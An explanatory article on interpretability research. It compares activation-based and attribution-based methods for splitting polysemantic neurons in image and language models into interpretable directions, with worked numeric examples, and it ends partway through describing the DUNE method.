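# Splitting polysemantic neurons into directions: activation-based and attribution-based methods compared

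## What are polysemantic neurons, directions and attributions?

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of simple numerical units called neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Both image models and language models contain such neurons, which make it hard to understand a network by describing each neuron and then how the neurons connect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, therefore look for better units of description. The usual candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons that ideally represents only one thing.

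Two families of methods search for these directions. Activation-based methods start from the values that neurons take on a set of inputs. Sparse autoencoders, in their usual form, are activation-based. They are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild those values from a few entries of a large dictionary. Attribution-based methods calculate backwards through the network to score how much one part contributes to another, then look for structure in the scores.

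### Neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer produces a number called its activation. Together, these numbers form the layer's activation vector. A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns a photograph into a point in a 500-dimensional space, with each neuron as one coordinate. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, the convention is that "neuron" means a whole channel, which is one filter's responses across the image.

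A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer. Its value on an input is the weighted sum of the activations:

v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that a network's features correspond to such directions. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a French sentence. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three without committing firmly to any.

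Even if features are directions, the activation function gives researchers a reason to look at single neurons. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues explain that this distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Without such a function, as in the word vectors of a language model, one could rotate all the coordinates, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have exactly the same network. There is therefore no particular reason to expect individual coordinates of those vectors to be meaningful.

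### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element.

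This kind of check matters because a neuron can also look polysemantic when the observer lacks the concept that ties its inputs together. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) found neurons like 4e:55 in ResNet-50, another image classifier, that respond to visually unrelated things such as lipstick and boars. Elhage and colleagues write that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match a clean feature. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that explanations that split a language-model neuron's behavior into several meanings track its activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

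Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem because they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

### Superposition, and polysemanticity without it

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Although at most n directions in an n-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

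A small case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how this can work. Take a layer of two neurons and three features, and point the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot product with each feature's direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct readout of 1 for A and 0 for the others. The same works when B or C appears alone, so two neurons can carry three features without error when only one is present at a time.

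The readout becomes inaccurate when features occur together. If A and B are both present at strength 1, it gives 0.5 for each. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), so no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate how much information is lost in a smaller case, where two independent features share one neuron with opposite signs. If each feature is present 5% of the time, a ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

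Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a set of artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became sparser, the networks kept more of them, at angles other than 90 degrees. The researchers stress that it is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Olah and colleagues found at least one suggestive case in InceptionV1. A neuron in one layer detects cars and little else, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network seldom has to tell cars and dogs apart in the same patch of an image, so sharing neurons does little harm.

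Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so a researcher who studied either neuron alone would find it hard to interpret. Yet the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is the arrangement of one feature per neuron rotated by 45 degrees, and rotating it back fully separates the features.

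If a layer's features are only rotated relative to its neurons, a method just has to find better axes, and there are at most as many of these as neurons. A layer in superposition has more feature directions than neurons, so no change of axes can give each feature its own axis. Polysemantic neurons occur in both cases, so finding one does not show which case applies.

### Three ways to score a contribution

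Attribution means dividing credit for a number among the things that helped produce it. In a neural network, that number, called the target, might be the output score for "cat" or the activation of one neuron in the middle. The simplest way to measure an earlier neuron's contribution is to switch it off, run the network again and see how much the target changes, but this takes one run per neuron. A backward pass needs much less computation. It starts at the target and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, which gives the target's derivative with respect to every earlier neuron at once.

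Consider one ReLU neuron, n, fed by four neurons in the layer below. Let these respond to whiskers, fur, chrome and grass, with weights into n of 2, 1, 3 and 0. A constant, called the bias, subtracts 1:

n = ReLU(2 × whiskers + 1 × fur + 3 × chrome + 0 × grass − 1)

If the four activations for a photograph of a cat on a lawn are 1, 1, 0 and 3, then n = ReLU(2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 2.

**Gradient times activation** is the simplest score. For an earlier neuron i with activation aᵢ and a target t, it is

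Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂t/∂aᵢ

Here the target is n, and since n is above zero, its derivative with respect to each earlier neuron is that neuron's weight. Whiskers scores 1 × 2 = 2 and fur scores 1 × 1 = 1. Chrome scores 0 because it is absent, and grass scores 0 because its weight is 0. The scores add up to 3, while n is 2, because they leave out the bias of −1.

**Integrated gradients** repairs the sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, were troubled by functions that level off. Their example is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient-based scores give x no credit for a rise that x alone caused. Their remedy is to choose a baseline a′, which stands for the absence of the input, and to average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values:

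Rᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂t/∂aᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at a′ + α(a − a′)

The original definition covers a network's inputs, but the formula works equally well for the neurons of an earlier layer. The scores add up to the target's value at the actual point minus its value at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

With a baseline of all zeros, n is off for the first third of the path, while the weighted sum is below 1, and on for the remaining two thirds. Whiskers therefore score 2 × ⅔ = 1.33 and fur scores 1 × ⅔ = 0.67, for a total of 2. These scores depend a good deal on the baseline. If the baseline is instead a picture that already has the fur and the grass and lacks only the whiskers, n is on for the whole path, so whiskers score 2 and fur scores 0. Both results are valid because they compare the photograph with different baselines.

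**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) uses no derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the target's own value, call it relevance, and hand it down a layer at a time. Their guiding constraint is conservation: the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy this. The basic one gives each lower neuron i a share of the relevance Rⱼ of a higher neuron j, in proportion to what i fed into j:

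Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ

In the example, whiskers contributed 2 and fur contributed 1, so they split the relevance of 2 in a two-to-one ratio and again get 1.33 and 0.67. This matches integrated gradients because the network is tiny and the baseline is zero. In a deeper network, different neurons switch on at different points along the path, so the two methods generally give different results.

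Small choices within LRP also change the scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a common variant that includes the bias in the denominator and adds a tiny constant, ε, to avoid division by zero. The denominator in the example then becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and whiskers and fur score 2 and 1, the same scores as gradient times activation gives. The paper also proves that this variant equals gradient times activation whenever all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states the equivalence only for networks without biases, with the same rule in every layer and a zero baseline, which is the safer version to rely on when a paper doesn't specify its denominator.

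| Cat on a lawn | Whiskers | Fur | Chrome | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, only whiskers missing from baseline | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, bias left out of denominator | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, bias counted in denominator | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

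The grass column is the one to notice. Grass has the largest activation in the layer, and every attribution method gives it zero.

### What is present, what made the neuron fire, and what its firing does

For a photograph of a car on the same lawn, the network's lower-layer activations are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The neuron computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, the same value as for the cat, so its activation alone cannot distinguish the two photographs. The activations of the whole lower layer can, but they also reflect the grass and would change with anything else in the scene, whether or not it affects the neuron under study.

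Gradient times activation gives scores of 2 for whiskers and 1 for fur on the cat photograph, and 3 for chrome on the car photograph. These scores are upstream attributions, which measure how much each earlier neuron contributed to the activation of the neuron being explained. Dreyer and colleagues argue that activations depend on all the features in an image, while attributions computed backwards from one neuron are specific to that neuron's function, and they base their method on this difference.

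A different question is what the neuron's firing does to the rest of the network. Suppose the final score for "dog" is 10 − 3n. The formula is the same as before, but n has moved from the place of the target to the place of the source:

n × ∂(dog score)/∂n = 2 × (−3) = −6

This is a downstream attribution. The neuron lowers the dog score by 6 for both the cat and the car, so only the upstream scores separate the two photographs in this example.

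Two inputs can also give a neuron the same upstream scores but different downstream scores. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(n + h − 3), where h is another neuron in the same layer as n. Suppose also that two cat photographs produce identical activations in the layer below n, except in one neuron that feeds only h, so that h is 2 for one photograph and 0 for the other. The upstream scores of n are the same for both photographs. Downstream, n contributes 2 when h is 2 and nothing when h is 0, because the later neuron then stays off. Neither kind of score can replace the other, because upstream scores depend on the weights below a neuron and downstream scores depend on the weights above it.

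Downstream scores can be computed for directions as well as neurons. The score for a direction is the amount of that direction present in the activation vector, multiplied by the rate at which the target changes as the activations move along that direction.

Papers call both kinds of score "attribution", often without distinguishing them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they credit input features, training examples, or internal components such as neurons. All three types explain the model's output, so the paper's "component attribution" is downstream in the sense used here. An upstream score explains a hidden neuron rather than the output, so it falls outside this scheme. Two papers can therefore both report that attributions split a neuron into clean parts, when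 one has found parts with different causes and the other has found parts with different effects.

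## How can activations alone split one neuron into several directions?

When a neuron responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts, the other neurons in its layer usually respond differently to the two. A cat photograph may also activate neurons for fur, and a car photograph neurons for wheels. The activation vectors of the images that activate the neuron most may therefore fall into separate groups, even though the neuron's own value is high in all of them. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) groups these images and takes the average activation vector of each group as a direction. This method needs no labels and no backward pass.

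### From 100 images to a few directions

The researchers used Inception V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. To save computation, they used 130 random images per class. They mainly studied Mixed_7b, a 2,048-neuron layer near the end of the network.

The method averages each neuron's responses over all positions in the image, which turns every image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, φ(x). This also discards the positions of things, so an apple and the lawn around it end up in the same vector. For the neuron under study, the method keeps the 100 images with the highest values and measures the Euclidean distance between every pair, using the whole layer:

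d(x, y) = √( Σᵢ (φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(y))² )

The neuron under study is used mainly to select the images. It has little influence on the distances between them, because it contributes only one of the 2,048 terms in this sum and its activation is high for all 100 images.

O'Mahony and colleagues group the images using agglomerative clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The researchers therefore don't have to choose the number of clusters for each neuron in advance, but they do have to choose the threshold, which they set to 15.

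This gives a number of clusters, C. A second algorithm, k-means, then divides the same images into C clusters by assigning each image to the nearest cluster center, recomputing the centers, and repeating until they settle. With the centers known, the method can discard outliers, meaning images that are unlike the rest of their cluster. This step comes from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which clustered pieces of images from one class instead of the top images of one neuron. O'Mahony and colleagues also drop any cluster with fewer than five images. Each remaining cluster cⱼ gives one direction, its concept vector, which is the cluster's average rescaled to length 1:

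vⱼ = mⱼ / ‖mⱼ‖, where mⱼ = (1/|cⱼ|) × Σ φ(x), summed over the images x in cⱼ

### Apples, sports fields and divers

Neuron 35 responds strongly to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show a net-like pattern. The method finds three clusters but drops the one with the nets because it is too small, so it can miss a concept just because the dataset contains few examples of it. The other two clusters give two concept vectors. The images with the largest projections along one vector show apples, and those along the other show sports scenes. In feature visualization, an image optimized for the neuron was not interpretable, but optimizing for the apple vector gave round shapes with a dent for the stem, and optimizing for the sports vector gave large green areas like playing fields.

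These clean results cover only part of what activates the neuron. The method discarded outliers and the small cluster, which left 52 of the 100 images. The other 48 also activate the neuron strongly, but the method did not use them to compute either vector.

The method also found two directions each for neuron 5 (peacocks and vans) and neuron 27 (toilet paper rolls and the faces of one dog breed). Neuron 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shapes, gave only one cluster. Most of the neurons the researchers analyzed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree. A follow-up by the same group, *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023), applied the clustering to individual neurons of the same layer and again found that many had at least two clusters. The researchers then applied it to the axes along which the layer's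 activations vary most, and most of these had only one cluster.

O'Mahony and colleagues report that images project much more strongly onto their concept vector than onto the neuron's own direction. For the images in the cluster, this is weak evidence. The normalized average is the direction with the highest average projection for the images that went into it, so even a random handful of images would project onto their normalized average at least as strongly, on average, as onto the neuron's direction.

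### A test with eight people

The researchers tested whether people think the images along a vector belong together, using eight participants, including three domain experts. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers took concepts from the first eight neurons and selected images at random from those with the largest projections. Four questions asked participants to spot an image from a different concept vector among four images that shared a concept, and all eight participants got every question right. They also judged whether a given label fit each of four sets of images, and agreed that it did in 31 of 32 judgments (97%). In the remaining one, a domain expert wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal".

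The participants were clearly not guessing, since a guess would be right about one time in five. But all eight answered the same four questions, so the test covered only four sets of images. If half of the method's concept vectors were incoherent, four chosen at random would still all be coherent about 6% of the time. The test also had no baseline, such as the neuron's own top images, so it can't show how much the clustering helped.

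Larger tests of related methods gave similar or somewhat lower scores. Graziani and colleagues asked 30 people ten intruder questions, and 88% of the answers were right. The participants saw only the parts of each image that matched the concept, and the vectors came from a different starting point, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Ghorbani and colleagues, also with 30 participants, found 99% accuracy for concepts from their algorithm and 97% for human-labeled concepts. A score near 100% is therefore believable, but intruder tests also seem easy to pass.

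### What counts as one concept

Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of which contain scuba divers. At a threshold of 15, the method separates the divers from general scenes such as coral. At a slightly higher threshold, it merges them:

| Distance threshold | Clusters for neuron 35 | Clusters for neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 (apples, sports, nets) | 2 (underwater scenes, divers) |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
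| 30 | 1 | 1 |

The distances in the table carry some information, because apples and sports stay apart at thresholds where divers and coral have already merged. But no particular distance separates related things from unrelated ones. At the threshold the researchers chose, both neurons get two concept vectors, although only neuron 35 is clearly polysemantic.

O'Mahony and colleagues consider the threshold useful because it lets users decide how fine-grained their concepts should be. They also suggest that concepts may vary continuously within a layer, in which case there may be no correct number of concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues ran into the same problem when their algorithm returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts. They couldn't tell whether the network represents these differently or whether the three should be a single "ocean" concept.

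The threshold is also hard to transfer. It has to suit the range of distances in a given layer, and it depends on the number of images. The researchers use Ward's rule, under which the cost of merging two clusters A and B is the resulting increase in squared distances within clusters:

|A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Larger clusters are therefore less likely to merge than smaller ones whose averages are equally far apart. A threshold tuned on 100 images would tend to leave more clusters if applied to 200.

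Other methods also require this choice but handle it differently. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) split neurons in the language model GPT2-small using a threshold on the angle between vectors, which ignores their length. It also kept the full tree of mergers to show which clusters are closely related. *DUNE* (2026), an attribution-based method, uses an algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves out ambiguous points.

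### What every image has in common

Averaging cancels out whatever varies from image to image, but keeps everything that the images share. Suppose a layer has four neurons: the polysemantic one, one for round red things, one for green fields, and one for daylight, which is present in nearly every photograph. Suppose also that the two clusters have these averages:

- apples: (2, 3, 0, 6)
- sports: (2, 0, 3, 6)

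Each has length 7, and dividing by that length gives the concept vectors (0.29, 0.43, 0, 0.86) and (0.29, 0, 0.43, 0.86). Daylight is the largest entry in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For these two vectors it is 0.82, even though apples and sports are unrelated. If the average over the whole dataset is (0, 0, 0, 6), subtracting it first leaves (2, 3, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 3, 0), and the similarity falls to 0.31.

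O'Mahony and colleagues don't subtract anything in their formula. Language models provide evidence that this can matter, because their activations tend to be offset from zero in a consistent direction. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average most resembled. All three gave the same five words, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the closest words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

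They also tested using averages to make the model GPT-J-6B carry out simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer, subtracting the general average raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it did not help at every layer. The effect may not be as large in Inception V3, but the reason for it applies there too. The activations in Mixed_7b come out of ReLUs and are never negative, so anything present in all the images adds to the average and can't cancel out.

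### Directions from labeled examples

An older way to find directions has a comparison built in. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, or CAVs. A researcher collects images of a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random images. A linear classifier then learns a direction v and a constant b that separate the two sets of activation vectors:

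v · a + b > 0 for images with the concept, and v · a + b < 0 for the others

The CAV, v, comes from activations alone, but TCAV, the test built on it, also needs gradients. TCAV measures how often a small step along v would raise the score of a class, such as "zebra".

Sets of around 30 images were enough in some of their experiments. The main drawback is that someone has to choose and label the concept beforehand, so the method can't find concepts that nobody thought of. O'Mahony and colleagues instead start from a neuron, find its directions, and then look at the images to learn what those directions might mean.

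Labels don't guarantee the intended meaning either. Kim and colleagues note that even a random set of images produces a CAV, so they typically retrain the CAV 500 times against different random images and reject concepts whose results aren't consistent. A classifier also uses anything that helps separate the two sets. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Navigating Neural Space* by adding known concepts to images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions. The classifier's direction separated the images better, but a simpler vector, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, was closer to the concept's true direction.

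This is the subtraction that the clustering method lacks, but its result depends on what one subtracts. In the four-neuron example, apples minus the dataset average is (2, 3, 0, 0). Apples minus sports is (0, 3, −3, 0), which means something like "apples rather than sports fields" and gives the polysemantic neuron no weight. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that CAVs in general can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that this choice can substantially change what a CAV means in a skin cancer application.

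### Apples or orchards?

A general average can't remove things that occur mainly alongside the concept. If most sports pictures show grass, their average contains grass, and we can't tell from activations alone whether the neuron responds to the sport, the grass or both. The green areas in the visualization for neuron 35 fit any of these explanations.

Labels don't solve this problem, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* with 148 concepts in ResNet-50. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then trained a second classifier with only these mistakes as its "horse" examples. The second classifiers recognized the real concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions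 had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which suggests that much of an ordinary CAV consists of features that accompany the concept rather than the concept itself.

Context can also determine how images are clustered. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used k-means on activations to sort the training images of a class into ten groups. For fishing reels, some of the groups differed mainly in whether the background was white, dark, ocean blue or forest green. These groups reflect real differences between the images, but a neuron that detects reels may respond to the reel in the same way in all of them.

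One remedy is to weight the activations by how strongly they affect the neuron. Foote took the vector that a GPT2-small neuron receives from the layer below and multiplied each entry by the neuron's weight for it, which removes entries that don't affect the neuron. When he clustered the weighted vectors instead of the unweighted ones, the typical distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. These figures don't prove that the new clusters are more accurate, because he measured one set of distances on unweighted vectors and the other on weighted ones, but he had the impression that the new clusters contained fewer errors. The weighted entries are close to upstream attributions, which Dreyer and colleagues use in place of activations.

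## How can attributions split the same neuron?

Attribution-based methods group a neuron's inputs by what made the neuron fire. In the earlier example, whiskers and fur made it fire for the cat photograph, and chrome made it fire for the car. If the causes differ in this way across the images that activate a neuron most, the images' upstream scores should fall into groups, one for each of the neuron's meanings.

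### One circuit per feature

Attributions can split a neuron only if different features activate it through different paths in the network. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each feature has its own circuit (a set of neurons and the connections between them) and that a neuron becomes polysemantic when several circuits share it.

The car neuron in InceptionV1 fits this assumption. Olah and colleagues found that it detects wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. Its output goes to neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, so one of these dog neurons should get its input from the car neuron when the picture shows a car, and from other neurons when the picture shows a dog.

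In a counterexample from the same network, two mirrored pathways process left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers, and each pathway inhibits the other. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. The upstream scores of such a neuron would probably form two groups, so a method that treats each group as a separate meaning would report two features where most people would see one.

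These methods can also make the opposite mistake and fail to separate two features. Suppose a neuron in the layer below already responds to both cats and cars, and the neuron under study gets nearly all its input from it. The scores for cats and cars are then almost identical, and no clustering can separate them. All the methods in this section use scores from only one layer back. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering scores from the full circuit, which might help, but they leave this to future work.

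### Sorting images with PURE

Dreyer and colleagues apply their method, PURE, to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, they collect the 100 ImageNet images that activate it most. For each image, they run a backward pass from the neuron to the layer below and compute gradient times activation for every neuron in that layer. These scores form the image's attribution vector. K-means then divides the 100 vectors into clusters, two in most of the experiments. The center of each cluster, its centroid, represents a virtual neuron, a part of the original neuron that exists only for analysis. To assign a new image to a virtual neuron, they compute the image's attribution vector and pick the nearest centroid.

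In the example with whiskers, fur, chrome and grass, the cat's scores, (2, 1, 0, 0), can serve as one centroid and the car's, (0, 0, 3, 0), as the other. A new photograph shows a cat with a shiny collar, and its lower-layer activations are 0.5, 2, 0.2 and 6. Multiplying these by the neuron's weights of 2, 1, 3 and 0 gives the attribution vector (1, 2, 0.6, 0). This vector is 1.5 from the cat centroid and 3.3 from the car centroid, so the method assigns the photograph to the cat virtual neuron.

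Some of the real splits are just as clear. PURE separated one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

However, K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, so two clusters are no evidence that a neuron has two meanings. Even a neuron that responds only to chains gets two. Some neurons seem to have three meanings, which two clusters can't separate properly. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also used a separate image model to measure how different the clusters' images are. Most neurons in ResNet-50 gained a little from being split, but only a few hundred of the 2,048 gained a lot, which suggests that these are more polysemantic.

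The clusters can also follow the dataset's classes instead of the neuron's meanings. For one neuron, many of the top images showed lacewings, a kind of insect. Their attribution vectors were so close together that the whole clustering no longer matched what the images looked like.

Assigning each image to only one centroid can also hide a concept that contributes to the neuron's activation. Suppose the cat is sitting on the car, so that the scores are (2, 1, 3, 0). Whiskers and fur together contribute as much as chrome does, but the vector is 2.2 away from the car centroid and 3 away from the cat centroid. PURE would assign the photograph to the car virtual neuron, leaving the cat out of the explanation.

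Each entry in a centroid measures the contribution of a neuron in the layer below, rather than its activation. Adding the centroid to the activations of the neuron's own layer would make no sense, because the entries belong to different neurons. PURE therefore sorts inputs, but it does not by itself provide a direction that researchers could use to steer the network.

### An attribution can be a rescaled activation

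Although PURE uses a backward pass, it is closer to activation-based clustering than this suggests. When the layer below feeds the neuron through a single linear step, and the neuron is on, each attribution is just the earlier neuron's activation times its weight:

Rᵢ = wᵢ × aᵢ

Foote clusters this product in GPT2-small without using a backward pass. Summing its entries, adding the bias and applying the activation function gives the neuron's activation, so the product is an intermediate step in the network's computation.

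The weights stay the same for every input, so they only stretch or shrink the axes of the earlier layer. For two inputs with earlier activations a and b, the squared distance between their attribution vectors is

Σᵢ wᵢ² × (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Clustering attributions is therefore the same as clustering the earlier layer's activations with a distance that gives more weight to neurons that more strongly affect the neuron under study.

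This can change which images count as similar. Compare the cat on the lawn, with activations (1, 1, 0, 3), to the same cat indoors, with (1, 1, 0, 0), and to the car on the lawn, with (0, 0, 1, 3):

| Distance from the cat on the lawn | To the cat indoors | To the car on the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier activations | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Attributions | 0 | 3.7 |

The activations for the cat on the lawn are closer to those for the car than to those for the same cat indoors, because the first two pictures both contain grass. The grass doesn't affect the attributions, because its weight is zero. Attributions can also help show whether a neuron detects apples or orchards. Even if every apple picture contains trees, the trees drop out of the attributions when the neuron has no weight on the neurons that respond to them. If it does have such a weight, the trees should count, because they help the neuron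 fire.

In this linear case, one can recover activations from attributions. Dividing each entry of a PURE centroid by the corresponding weight gives the cluster's average activation in the layer below, except for neurons with a weight of zero. That average is a direction, but it belongs to the layer below and comes from activations.

The equivalence no longer holds when the backward pass crosses more than one layer. Different inputs then activate different intermediate neurons, so the derivatives also vary between inputs, and no fixed rescaling of the activations can reproduce the attributions.

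O'Mahony and colleagues cluster activations from the neuron's own layer, while PURE clusters weighted activations from the layer below. If one method gives better clusters, the reason could be the weights or the choice of layer. Foote isolated the effect of the weights by using the same layer with and without them.

### From virtual to explicit splits

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features. PURE leaves the network unchanged and only provides a label, such as "this image belongs to the first virtual neuron". Feature visualization works by increasing a number, and steering works by changing something in the network, so a label isn't enough for either.

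*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) calls such a split "virtual" and proposes an explicit one, in which each part becomes a unit of the network with its own weights. *DUNE* also classes the concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues as virtual. That seems a little harsh, because those vectors are directions in the neuron's own layer, and O'Mahony and colleagues visualized them. But unlike the parts of an explicit split, the vectors don't add up to the original neuron.

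### Splitting a channel with class labels

Hesse and colleagues split channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. They first use downstream scores to find channels that matter to more than one class. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total attribution to the class score in more than 75% of that class's training images.

A channel that is relevant to two classes isn't necessarily polysemantic, since two dog breeds might both rely on a general dog detector. To tell the difference, the researchers compute upstream scores, which are gradient times activation from the layer below to the channel, and average them over all training images of each class. They treat the channel as polysemantic if the two average vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5. They chose this cutoff by hand, after checking that almost all pairs of classes below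 it were also far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings. For instance, channel 1660 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two vectors have a similarity of 0.47.

The researchers then insert a new layer in front of the channel's layer. In this new layer, three channels take the place of the original. Consider a neuron whose value before the activation function is

2 × whiskers + 3 × chrome + 1 × round shapes − 1

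where cats' eyes and cars' headlights both count as round shapes. The first new channel is for cats. It starts with a copy of all the weights and loses those that mainly serve cars, which are the ones where

ρ × (average relevance for cars) > (average relevance for cats)

ρ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the more the relevance for cars has to exceed that for cats before the weight is cut. Hesse and colleagues set ρ automatically by searching for the value at which each new channel responds most strongly to its own class compared with the other channel.

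Here the cat channel loses chrome, and the car channel loses whiskers. Both keep round shapes, so adding them would count round shapes twice. The third channel, called the residual channel, keeps only the shared weights, and subtracting its output corrects the double count. The result is exactly the original value.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether the new channels respond to the right images. For a given class, the matching channel had on average 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation, while the other channel's activation was slightly negative. Feature visualizations of the two parts of channel 1660 also looked more like a clock and a cauliflower, though some cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image. The researchers suspect the shared weights caused these leftover patterns.

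The residual channel was close to zero on average, which Hesse and colleagues take to mean that it carries very little information. This is plausible, but a sum near zero can also result from large positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

The need for labels is a bigger limitation. The method can only find meanings that belong to different classes, so it would fail to split a channel that responds to both the wheels and the windshields of the same kind of car. It also splits a channel into only two concepts at a time, although the researchers expect that repeated splitting could handle more.

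### Splitting a neuron without labels or a residual

*DUNE* describes a method that needs no labels and no residual channel. Like PURE, it starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most, and like the method of Hesse and colleagues, it builds the result into the weights. It works as follows:

1. Collect the k places where the neuron is most active. A place is a position in an image for a convolutional network, or a token for a transformer, which splits its input into small pieces called tokens. One image can therefore appear several times.
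2. For each place, multiply the activations of the layer below by the neuron's incoming weights. This gives the contribution vector, c = W ⊙ q, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
3. Rescale every contribution vector to length 1, so that only the mix of contributions matters and not their overall strength.
4. Cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm mentioned earlier, which also gives each point a probability of belonging to its cluster.
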